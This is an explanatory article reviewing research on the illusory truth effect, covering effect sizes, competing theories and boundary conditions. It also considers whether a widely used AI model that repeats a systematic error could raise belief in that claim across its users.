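# Illusory truth from repeated AI answers: can one widely used model make claims believed by repeating them?

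## What is the illusory truth effect, and how could one AI model produce it at scale?

The illusory truth effect, which psychologists also call the truth effect, is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. It is called "illusory" because repetition adds no evidence that the statement is true.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first described the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They gave college students lists of 60 statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, and asked how certain they were that each statement was true or false. The statements were plausible claims about politics, sports, the arts and other fields, and few students would have known whether they were true. Hassan and Barber (2021) quote two of them in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*: "Lithium is the lightest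 of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because capybaras are rodents.

Some statements appeared in every session, and the others appeared only once. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the other statements did not change, so the students had not become more trusting in general. They also don't seem to have looked up the answers, because ratings rose for false statements as well as true ones. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people apparently judge whether a plausible statement is true partly by how often they have encountered it.

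Psychologists have since found the same pattern with many other kinds of material. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (September 2026) lists rumours, opinions, fake news, product claims and health information.

### The standard experiment

Most later experiments have an exposure phase, in which participants read or hear a set of statements, and a test phase, in which they rate a mixture of those statements and new ones. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the repeated statements and the new ones. The 1977 comparison was slightly different because it followed the same statements from one session to the next.

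Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a large experiment of this type online. To find statements that people would be unsure about, they collected 240 trivia statements and had 78 people in the UK each rate a quarter of them. They kept the 64 true and 64 false statements whose ratings were closest to the middle of the scale. One of the true ones was "The area between the eyebrows is called the Glabella".

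In the exposure phase, participants read 64 of these statements and sorted each into a topic, such as geography or sports. Sorting ensured that they read every statement without having to think about whether it was true. If they had rated its truth at this point, they might later have tried to stay consistent with their first answer. In the test phase, which followed immediately, they rated 16 of the old statements mixed with 16 new ones on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Among the 567 people in the analysis, old statements averaged 4.80 and new ones 4.12. The choice of trivia could not have produced this gap, because different participants got different statements as old and as new.

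A single repetition can produce the illusory truth effect. In the typical experiment, a participant sees a statement, sees it again shortly afterwards, and rates it as truer than a new statement. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) catalogued 181 studies and found that 85% of them presented each statement only once in the exposure phase. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia up to 27 times and found that ratings kept rising with more repetitions, but the largest increase came at the second viewing.

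The typical experiment in the same catalogue is narrow. Three quarters of the studies used trivia, and most ran both phases in a single session. In 82%, the test phase used the same wording as the exposure phase (verbatim repetition). Only 4% repeated the meaning in different words (gist repetition). A chatbot seldom phrases an answer the same way twice, so gist repetition is closer to what its users see.

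### How researchers express the size of the effect

A gap of 0.68 points on a seven-point scale is hard to compare with a gap on a six-point scale, or with a study that only let people answer "true" or "false". Researchers therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average. The result, d, tends to come out too large in small samples. Multiplying it by a correction factor, J, gives Hedges' g. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, use these formulas, where n is the number of participants:

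d = (average for old statements − average for new statements) / standard deviation

J = 1 − 3 / (4(n − 1) − 1)

g = J × d

Suppose 20 people give old statements an average rating of 4.5 and new ones 4.1, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Then d is 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40. The correction factor is 1 − 3/75 = 0.96, so g is about 0.38. With 200 people, the correction would almost vanish, and g would be 0.40.

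If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.38 would move a rating from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. But g depends on the spread of the ratings as much as on the size of the gap. If the standard deviation had been 2.0, the same 0.4-point gap would have given a g of only 0.19.

The same people usually rate both the old and the new statements, so the calculation also needs the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Ye and colleagues found that none of the publications they included reported this correlation in the text, so they calculated it from raw data where they could and otherwise used a typical value. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found an average g of 0.37 across the literature. They excluded every study that showed a statement more than once before the test, so this figure describes the effect of a single earlier exposure.

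### From one experiment to one model

The hypothesis about AI takes the laboratory finding and gives it a speaker with an enormous audience. A model that answers the same question for very many people could, in principle, make a claim seem truer just by giving it again and again. Four conditions would all have to hold:

1. Many users get the same claim. The quantity to measure is the claim rate, the share of a model's answers to a given question, over all users and wordings, that assert the claim.
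2. The same person meets the claim more than once.
3. Repetition raises belief when the speaker is a chatbot, as it does when a bare statement appears on an experimenter's screen.
4. The individual shifts in belief add up across a population.

No known experiment tests all four conditions together. Researchers can measure the first, how often models make a claim, without human participants. The second, how often one person meets the claim, requires studying people's habits, and the third requires psychological experiments with chatbots. The fourth has so far mostly been inferred.

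The first two conditions are easy to confuse because "repetition" can mean that a model gives many people the same answer or that one person encounters the same claim more than once. The illusory truth effect depends on what an individual has encountered before. If a model tells a million people something once, the size of that audience does not by itself strengthen the effect.

Repetition across people still makes repetition within one person more likely, though how much more likely is an empirical question. In the laboratory, one earlier encounter with a claim is enough to produce the effect, so a single AI answer can serve as the first exposure. If the person later comes across the claim in a newspaper, or hears it from a friend or the same chatbot, that is a repetition. If they had already heard it from a relative years ago, the chatbot's first answer is itself the repetition. The more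 people who get the claim from a model, the more people might pass it on.

### An invented example

Suppose a model tells people that microwaving spinach destroys most of its iron. This is false because iron is a chemical element, which no kitchen appliance can destroy. But the claim sounds reasonable to anyone who has heard that cooking destroys some of the vitamins in vegetables, and few people would know offhand that it is false. Psychologists pick similar statements for their experiments. The quantities below are made up unless a source is named.

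If a million people a year ask the model how to get more iron from vegetables, and the claim rate is 80%, the model gives the claim to 800,000 of them. The claim is a systematic error, a false claim that a model makes in most of its answers to a question. If the model instead made a different mistake each time, it might make just as many errors in total, but few users would get the same one.

One of the 800,000 is a woman with low iron who reads the answer in March. In May she asks the chatbot for a week of lunches, and its answer repeats the remark about microwaving in slightly different words. She could instead have seen the claim again through her sister, who uses the same chatbot, or on a recipe website. Suppose that a quarter of the 800,000, or 200,000 people, see the claim again in ways like these. The other 600,000 never see it again, so the effect can't occur in them.

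The third condition concerns what happens to her belief in May. She may well have believed the claim in March because she trusted the answer to her question, as she would trust a pharmacist. That kind of belief depends on trust in the source, not on repetition. The illusory truth effect is only what the earlier encounter adds when she meets the claim again. An experimenter could separate the two by comparing people who got the claim from a chatbot once with people who got it several times, since a second identical answer from the same model adds little new evidence. The effect may also work differently for an answer she asked for and read with her own health in mind than for trivia she sorted into topics for a small payment.

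Suppose, though, that repetition adds 0.4 points on a seven-point scale for each of the 200,000. Spread over the million people who asked, the average shift is

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.08 points.

The conditions multiply, so a low value for any one makes the product small. If only one person in a hundred encountered the claim again, the average shift would be 0.0032 points.

A small change in the average rating can mean that many people change sides. If the 200,000 would have rated the claim 3.8 on average without the earlier encounter, they would have been just on the "false" side of the midpoint. Suppose they now rate it 4.2 on average. Single ratings in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4. If ratings follow a bell curve with that spread, the share of people above the midpoint rises from about 44% to about 56%. About 23,000 people who would otherwise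 have leaned towards "false" would now lean towards "true". Very few of them would notice anything, and no single conversation would look like persuasion.

Whether these shifts add up depends on their direction and on how long they last. If people took advice from many unconnected sources, some would hear that microwaving destroys iron and others that it does no harm, and repetition would strengthen both beliefs. A single model with a high claim rate moves its users in the same direction. The shifts also have to exist at the same time to affect, say, public opinion or what people buy. If each shift lasted a month and the second encounters fell evenly over the year, only about 1,900 of the 23,000 would be on the "true" side because of repetition on any given day.

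## Why does repetition make a claim seem truer?

The dominant explanation of the illusory truth effect is processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes in a statement. On this account, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take the feeling of ease as a sign that the statement is true.

When the woman in the invented example reads in May that microwaving spinach destroys its iron, she has already worked out once what such a sentence means, so she reads it a little faster and connects spinach, microwaves and iron with less effort. She has no reason to ask why it feels easy, and she may have forgotten the answer she read in March. If she then wonders whether the claim is right, and knows little about iron, the ease makes her more likely to think it is. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) treats judgements like hers as inferences from metacognitive experiences,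 that is, from how thinking feels rather than what the thought contains.

*Illusory implications* contrasts the fluency account with a simpler idea from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people at first believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. If he was right, the woman came to believe the claim in March just by understanding it. On the fluency account, the first encounter need not leave her believing the claim, and only has to make it easier to process the second time.

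Response times give some evidence about how repetition makes a claim seem truer. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analysed them with a diffusion model, which assumes that evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for judging a claim "true" or "false". The model uses people's answers and response times to estimate how fast the evidence builds up, whether they lean towards one answer from the start, and how much time they spend on everything else, such as reading. Among 75 participants, repetition made evidence for "true" build up faster, made people lean towards "true" from the start, and reduced the time they spent on everything else.

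A second experiment, with 81 people, separated reading from judging by having participants read a question and then judge a one-word answer. They read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true", but evidence no longer built up faster for those questions once the answer appeared. It built up faster only when the analysis included reading time, so people may start forming a judgement while reading. These results fit the fluency account, although response times show only that processing was faster, not that it felt easier.

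### Ease that does not come from repetition

If ease makes statements seem true, it should do so whatever its cause. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by changing the colour of the text. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the less legible statements true at about chance level, and the legible ones significantly more often. Colour is not evidence that a statement is true, and the experiment did not repeat any statements, so Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease by itself affects how true a statement seems.

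The effect of colour contrast on truth judgements was small, with a d of about 0.13, roughly a third of the average that Ye and colleagues found for repetition. It may also be unreliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies to check a later finding that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several that were hard. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, but neither the contrast nor the unexpected switch changed their truth judgements. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

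This weakens the best evidence for the fluency account from studies that don't involve repetition. The account could still be right, because repetition makes a sentence easier to understand as well as easier to see, while colour affects only how easy it is to see. But if ease of seeing adds little or nothing to perceived truth, it is too simple to say that people judge a claim truer whenever it is easier to process.

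### People can learn that easy means false

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn from experience to take ease of processing as a sign of truth, because statements that are easy to process do tend to be true. If so, different experience should be able to change what they have learned. Unkelbach therefore gave participants a learning phase in which the easy statements tended to be false. Afterwards the usual effect reversed, and participants were less likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to process.

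In a further experiment, participants learned the reversed connection from colour contrast and then judged a mix of new statements and ones they had seen before. The reversal carried over, so earlier exposure now made a statement seem less true. This result is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's idea, because people who automatically believe whatever they read should still have favoured the old statements. It also suggests that the ease from clear print and from repetition feels alike, or at least that people treat the two alike.

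Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe fluency as a cue in the sense of cue-learning theory. People often can't observe what they want to know, so they judge it from something they can observe, as a shopper judges a peach's ripeness from its colour. They keep using a cue as long as it tends to be right. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, separate the gain in fluency, which is automatic, from its interpretation, which is not. People can't choose to find a familiar sentence hard to read, but they can come to interpret the ease differently.

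How people interpret familiarity also depends on the question they are asked. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition could strengthen people's impression that a statement had been used as fake news, whether or not it was true. When the researchers did not specify a context for the judgement, repetition made statements seem less false, as usual. Someone who has often heard a statement in discussions of hoaxes might therefore take its familiarity as a sign that it is fake.

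Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, also taught people to associate fluency with falseness. They found the usual association between fluency and truth harder to reverse when people learned from repeated statements than when they learned from statements made easier to read by colour contrast. Repetition may therefore make claims seem truer through something besides a general feeling of ease.

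### When is ease a good guide to truth?

Relying on fluency can be reasonable, even though the word "illusory" makes the effect sound like a defect. A question usually has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. People who know the capital of Australia all say "Canberra", while people who don't might say "Sydney", "Melbourne" or something else. Suppose someone has heard 100 claims about the capital, of which 40 named Canberra, 30 Sydney, 20 Melbourne and 10 Perth. Canberra would be the most familiar answer even though most of the claims were wrong.

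Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, make the argument with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. They ask whether the process that produces a belief is reliable, meaning whether it usually leads to true beliefs. Fluency passes, they argue, provided that most of the statements a person has met were true. If "familiar" means that a statement feels easy because of earlier exposure, the theorem gives

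P(true | familiar) = P(familiar | true) × P(true) / [P(familiar | true) × P(true) + P(familiar | false) × P(false)]

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that half of the statements a person has to judge are true, that 60% of the true ones are familiar, and that only 20% of the false ones are. The probability that a familiar statement is true is then

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

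Familiarity has raised the probability that the statement is true from 50% to 75%, a useful gain from a feeling that takes no effort. If the person had met false statements as often as true ones, the probability would have stayed at 50% and familiarity would have been no help. If 80% of the false statements were familiar, it would fall to about 43%, and the person would do better to distrust familiar statements.

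Inferring truth from ease fails when a falsehood circulates more widely than the truth. Common misconceptions, slogans and advertising claims can all do this, and so could a systematic error in a widely used AI model. The inference also fails when the ease has a cause unrelated to truth. In a typical experiment, a computer picks at random which statements to show in the exposure phase, so familiarity from that phase doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. The participants are applying a rule that works fairly well elsewhere.

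Repetition can also mislead when the repeated claims share a source. Ten friends who each looked up Australia's capital provide more evidence than one friend who mentions it ten times. But the claim may feel equally easy to process in both cases, because that feeling doesn't reflect how many people independently checked the fact.

### The referential theory

*Truth by Repetition* reviews several explanations besides fluency. People may judge a statement's truth by how often they have met it, whether they recognise it, how familiar it feels, or what it connects to in memory. In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) introduced the last of these, the referential theory, as an alternative to the standard fluency account.

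The words of a statement correspond to things already in a person's memory, called references in the theory. For the spinach claim, these might include spinach, iron, microwave ovens and the idea that cooking destroys nutrients. Reading the claim activates these references and links them. When the person sees the claim again, the links already exist and fit it, and the person judges it true because more of what is in their memory is consistent with it.

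Unkelbach and Rom tested the theory in five experiments. The first three showed that perceived truth depends on how many references a statement has and on how coherent they are. In the fourth, people were also more inclined to believe new statements that shared references with earlier ones. The fifth tested conditions in which the theory predicts that repetition has no effect.

The theories make different predictions about contradictions. Suppose someone reads that microwaving spinach destroys its iron, and later that microwaving spinach preserves its iron. Nearly all the words are the same, so the second sentence should be easier to read than a new one, and on a simple fluency account it should seem somewhat truer. On the referential theory it should not, because the existing links conflict with it. Ye and colleagues report a similar argument from the psychologists Udry and Barber, that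 a repeated statement has to keep the same meaning to gain perceived truth, and shared concepts are not enough. Clear print makes a statement easier to read without adding any links, so an effect of print colour on perceived truth would favour the fluency account. The failure to replicate that effect fits the referential theory better.

Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, found that statements people have never read can also gain perceived truth if they can be inferred from ones they have. For example, someone who reads that one river is longer than a second, and that the second is longer than a third, can infer that the first is longer than the third. The study examined relations that allow such inferences and relations that don't. Zhou and Ding interpret the result as support for the referential theory.

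If the effect depended mainly on how easily people read familiar words, a chatbot answer that repeated a claim in new wording would lose much of it. If the effect depends on links between concepts, a paraphrase should keep most of it, and an answer that only implies the claim might also contribute.

The two theories are compatible, though. A statement whose references already fit together is probably also easier to understand. *The illusory certainty* similarly argues that coherent mental activity promotes the feeling of fluency, so both prior knowledge and repetition can produce it. If so, the referential theory explains where much of that fluency comes from.

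### Does knowledge come before fluency?

Many people could recognise that "Lyon is the capital of France" is false. Whether repetition can still make such a statement seem true depends on what they consult first, their knowledge or the feeling of ease. In 2015 the psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues expressed the two possibilities as multinomial processing tree models, which split a judgement into steps and give each step a probability:

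- K is the probability that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge and uses it.
- F is the probability that the person relies on fluency, which always leads to the answer "true".
- G is the probability of guessing "true" when the person uses neither.

If knowledge comes first, people who use it correctly reject the falsehood. Only the remaining share, 1 − K, can go wrong, either through fluency or through a guess:

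P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

If fluency comes first, a share F of people answer "true" without consulting what they know. Knowledge can help only the others:

P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

If K is 0.7, F is 0.2 and G is 0.5, the knowledge-first model gives 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18, and the fluency-first model gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.32. If fluency plays no part in judging new statements, F is 0 for them and both models give 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is the baseline for measuring the effect of repetition.

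| Share answering "true" | New (F = 0) | Repeated (F = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| False statement, knowledge first | 15% | 18% |
| False statement, fluency first | 15% | 32% |
| True statement, either model | 85% | 88% |

Repetition adds 3 percentage points to belief in the falsehood if people use knowledge first, and 17 if they use fluency first. With perfect knowledge (K = 1), the knowledge-first model predicts that nobody accepts the falsehood, while the fluency-first model predicts that 20% still do. The order makes no difference for true statements, because knowledge and fluency both lead to the answer "true". So only falsehoods can clearly distinguish the models, and they do so more clearly the better people know them to be false.

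Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not, so they concluded that knowledge does not protect people against the effect. But they had assumed that people recognise a falsehood as readily as a truth. Schmidt and Heck (2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. The knowledge-first model then fitted well, with K at 0.68 for well-known true statements and 0.26 for false ones.

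Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, explain why K might differ between true and false statements. A true statement closely matches the memory that confirms it, but to reject a false one such as "Lyon is the capital of France", a person has to think of Paris and then notice the conflict. Shechter and Klauer allowed for this difference when they compared the models on seven existing data sets, and neither model was clearly better.

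They then ran two experiments, with 324 people in total, to decide between the knowledge-first and fluency-first models. The first, with 198 people, followed the standard design but included falsehoods so implausible that almost anyone should reject them. Repetition had the smallest effect on these (d = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements). The knowledge-first model fitted these results, and no version of the fluency-first model did.

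In the second experiment, 126 German students saw a hint before each statement. A helpful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", while unhelpful hints were about unrelated topics. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the fluency-first model, but this result is less convincing. Helpful hints made people much more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition, as they should have if knowledge comes first. Repetition also raised belief in true statements more than in false ones, which neither model predicts, and the knowledge-first model fitted poorly by the usual statistical standard.

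Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments, with 170, 208 and 240 people, and cautiously reached a different conclusion. They told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false, and in the last two experiments they paid for correct answers. The fluency-first model fitted the data in all three. The original knowledge-first model did not fit in the second and third, but the version with separate values of K for truths and falsehoods did, and it did better than the fluency-first model in some of the analyses. In the third experiment, participants who expected three-quarters of the statements to be true accepted 29% of the well-known falsehoods when they were new and 44% when they were repeated.

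The choice of falsehoods may explain part of the disagreement. Schmidt and Heck estimated K at between 0.43 and 0.50 for their well-known falsehoods, so participants often failed to use knowledge that would have shown the statements were false. Shechter and Klauer's implausible statements were much more obviously false, but repetition still had some effect. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, also found that repetition raised the perceived truth of highly implausible statements. Either model can produce a small rise as long as K is below 1.

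F may also reflect recognition, familiarity or coherence in memory, not only reliance on fluency. In Schmidt and Heck's third experiment, F was 0.08 among people who expected mostly false statements and 0.26 among those who expected mostly true ones. Expectations should change how people guess, but it is unclear why they would change reliance on fluency so much.

When people know nothing relevant to a claim, the order doesn't matter. With K at 0, both models give F + (1 − F)G, which is 60% for a repeated falsehood in the example above and 50% for a new one. Someone who never learned that iron is an element can't use that fact to reject a claim under either model. The dispute is about whether people who did learn it think of it when a familiar claim about spinach comes up again.

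## How large is the effect, and when does it fail?

On average, one earlier exposure to a statement raises its perceived truth by about 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Ye and colleagues estimated this by combining 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. But the results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

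### How reliable is the average?

The published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small studies vary a lot by chance, and researchers and journals tend to publish the ones with a clear positive result. Ye and colleagues point out that 96% of the studies in an earlier review reported a statistically significant effect. In their own data, the less precise studies also tended to report larger effects. To correct for this, they used a method that fits a line to the effect sizes, where SE is a study's standard error:

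g = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

Large studies have small standard errors, so b₀, which is 0.37 here, is the effect the line predicts for a study of unlimited size. The method is less accurate when the true effects differ widely between studies, as they do here.

The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues in 2010, covered 51 studies and found a d of about 0.50 for the difference between old and new statements. It also found a d of 0.39 for the rise in ratings of the same statement from one session to the next, but Ye and colleagues left out studies that measured the effect that way. Their estimate of 0.37 should therefore be compared with 0.50 rather than 0.39. The correction for small studies probably explains much of the drop.

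Henderson and colleagues planned to update Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis but gave up. In that analysis, 23 of the 51 studies reported no standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues estimated them from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues concluded that too many papers omitted such figures for a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature. The same objection applies to Ye and colleagues' new meta-analysis, in which 136 of the 366 effect sizes lacked a standard deviation and 282 lacked the correlation between old and new ratings. Ye and colleagues filled these gaps with middling values from other studies, then repeated the calculation with the lowest and highest values, which gave average effects of 0.44 and 0.35. The missing figures would therefore have to be quite unusual to change the conclusion.

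They also had some concerns about the risk of bias in 139 of the 182 studies, usually because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, which left them free to choose which results to report. The effects in these studies did not differ significantly from those in the 43 studies with a low risk of bias. Nearly all the research took place in Europe and North America, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the world, where many chatbot users live.

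The spread around the average matters more for the AI hypothesis. Ye and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between them, which gives a total standard deviation of √0.202, or about 0.45. That is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie between −0.08 and 0.82, and roughly a fifth are below zero.

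Some of this spread is deliberate, because the data include conditions in which participants learned that a statement was false or judged its truth when they first saw it, and both weaken the effect. Some may also come from dividing effects by standard deviations that differ between studies. Together, the features that Ye and colleagues examined, such as the type of statement and the task in the exposure phase, explained about 37% of the variance between studies.

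### What do further repetitions add?

In two experiments, Hassan and Barber varied how many times people saw each statement. People rated how interesting a statement was every time it appeared, then came back a week later and rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6. All the statements were true but little known.

| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, 51 people | Average truth rating, 57 people |
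|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

A single exposure added 0.51 points to truth ratings in one experiment and 0.62 in the other. The next eight exposures together added 0.42 and 0.52. Going from nine exposures to 27 added only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. A logarithmic curve, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly, fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

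These exposures were unlike those in ordinary life. Participants saw 250 or 440 presentations of the same few dozen statements in about an hour, and the analysis included only about a third of those who signed up. Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022), in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, spread the repetitions over 15 days. They sent people trivia in five text messages a day and asked them to reply with a rating of how interesting each statement was. On day 16, 435 people rated the truth of ten key statements in an online survey. Counting the survey, they had seen each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

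Perceived truth rose with the number of views, again along a logarithmic curve:

rating after n views = rating after one view + c × ln(n)

Fazio and colleagues report an increase of 0.251 points on a six-point scale for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views. If so, each doubling of views adds 0.17 points, and 16 views add about 0.70 points compared with one. But their description of how they coded the number of views suggests that 0.251 is the gain per doubling, in which case 16 views add about 1.0 point. Either way, the effect was clearly present among people going about their daily lives. Spacing the messages several days apart made no significant difference compared with sending them on consecutive days, but the consecutive messages were also more recent, which could have hidden an advantage of spacing.

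If the curve holds generally, ten people who each see a claim one extra time gain about three times as much belief in total as one person who sees it ten extra times (10 × ln 2 = 6.9, compared with ln 11 = 2.4). A chatbot would therefore add more belief by showing a claim a second time to many people, where the curve is steepest, than by repeating it every day to the same user, where each repetition would soon add very little.

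Existing theories do not explain why later repetitions have less effect. Fazio and colleagues simulated the experiment with a model in which every encounter leaves an imperfect copy in memory, and a statement feels more familiar the more closely it matches those copies. The model reproduced the curve when familiar statements left poorer copies, but not when every encounter left an equally good one. Familiar statements might leave poorer copies because people pay less attention to what they have already seen, but the good fit does not prove that this is the reason.

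### How long can the gap between encounters be?

The effect weakens as the time between exposure and test grows, but it can last for weeks. In the meta-analysis, the average effect size (g) was 0.46 when the test came immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. The averages may not fall steadily because the studies also differed in other ways.

An experiment that changes only the delay gives better evidence. *The Trajectory of Truth* found that old statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones in an immediate test, and it also tested people later. According to Fazio and colleagues, the effect was largest when only minutes separated the two encounters and smaller after days or weeks. It was still there after a month. Fazio and colleagues also cite an older study that found an effect after three months, so an answer that the woman in the spinach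 example read in March could still have affected her in May.

All these delays run from an earlier encounter with a claim to the moment when someone judges it. They do not measure how long the judgement stays higher afterwards if the person never thinks about the claim again. That second period determines how many people on a given day hold a belief because of repetition.

### News headlines and conspiracy theories

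Repetition raises truth ratings less for news headlines than for trivia. Ye and colleagues found an average effect size (g) of 0.17 for headlines in the style of social media posts, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.34, compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements. A g of 0.17 moves a rating from the 50th percentile to only about the 57th. Ye and colleagues also cite work in which repetition did not reliably raise truth ratings for headlines phrased as questions.

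People may read social media posts more warily than trivia, but headlines also differ from trivia in how plausible they are. Experimenters usually choose trivia that people are unsure about, whereas many headlines are obviously true or false to readers, so repetition can change their ratings less.

*Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) reports a simulation and an experiment on this question. It proposes that repetition adds the same amount to an underlying sense of truth for every statement, but that the increase is hard to detect near the ends of the scale. Suppose that people answer "true" when this sense passes a threshold, that it varies between people along a bell curve, and that repetition raises it by 0.2 standard deviations. The share of people who accept a statement would then rise from 50% to 58%,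 from 5% to 7.4%, or from 1% to 1.7%, depending on where it started. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss the last two changes.

A test of conspiracy theories supports this account, though not strongly. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) followed up a study in which repetition raised belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theories in that study were less plausible to begin with, so Bowes and Fazio paired each conspiracy theory with a false trivia statement that people found about equally believable. For instance, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land.

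Among 296 people, repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale (d = 0.18) and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95 (d = 0.26). The difference between the two effects was not significant in the planned analysis (p = 0.061), but a second analysis found a slightly larger effect for trivia (p = 0.044). Matching for plausibility thus removed most, perhaps all, of the earlier gap. Both effects were well below the average for the literature, even though participants had seen the repeated statements only minutes before. One repetition does little to increase belief in a false claim that people already doubt.

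### Obvious falsehoods

Repetition can slightly raise the truth ratings of even those claims that almost nobody could believe, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". Earlier studies had found no effect for statements this implausible, so Lacassagne and colleagues used a more sensitive test. They showed each statement five times instead of once and used a scale from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). The average rating among 232 people rose from −43.6 for new statements to −41.2 for repeated ones.

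The gain was only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. The d of 0.28 is fairly normal for an illusory truth effect, but only because nearly everyone gave ratings close to "definitely false", which made the standard deviation small. Hardly anyone would have acted differently because of a change this small. Repetition can make people believe a claim only if they find it reasonably plausible or know nothing that rules it out.

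Only 53% of the participants rated repeated statements as truer on average than new ones. Another 19% rated both kinds the same, and 28% rated the repeated ones as less true. Some people may have taken familiarity as a sign of falsehood, but these results do not establish this. Lacassagne and colleagues found that the average difference between repeated and new ratings among the 28% was significantly below zero, but this was bound to happen because they had selected that group for having negative differences. Each person rated just eight statements of each kind, so chance alone would have put some people in that group.

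This is a wider problem for anyone who wants to know who is most susceptible. Some studies find that the effect depends on personality or thinking style, and others find no such link. Zajdler and Schnuerch, in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, argue that many experiments measure each person's effect too imprecisely to tell. They calculate reliability, the correlation to expect between two runs of the same experiment with the same people, as

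reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Here each person rates L old statements and L new ones, and γ is the size of the true differences between people relative to the random variation in a person's ratings. If γ were 0.3, eight statements of each kind would give a reliability of 0.26, and 100 of each would give 0.82. An experiment with a reliability of 0.26 could estimate the average effect well but reveal very little about which individuals it affects.

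### Opinions

Repetition may not make a statement seem truer if people have recognised it as an opinion. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, showed 181 people true statements, false statements and opinions such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". Participants first decided from the wording whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, and later rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements from 3.84 to 4.33 and those of true ones from 5.09 to 5.25, but opinions were rated about the same whether they were repeated (3.93) or new (3.99).

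A further analysis included only the repeated opinions that participants had correctly classified as opinions. These had an average rating of 3.78, significantly below the 3.99 for new opinions, which Riesthuis and Woods describe as a reversed illusory truth effect. The comparison is not quite fair because it excludes repeated opinions that participants mistook for facts but keeps all the new ones. The most obviously subjective statements might have received lower ratings even without repetition.

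In another of their experiments, people sorted the same kinds of statements by topic instead, and repetition then raised the ratings of opinions too. So the effect apparently depends on whether the reader has thought of a sentence as an opinion, rather than on whether it is one. This may explain why Ye and colleagues found an average g of 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims, since few experiments ask participants to notice that they are reading an opinion. That average is based on only 12 effect sizes.

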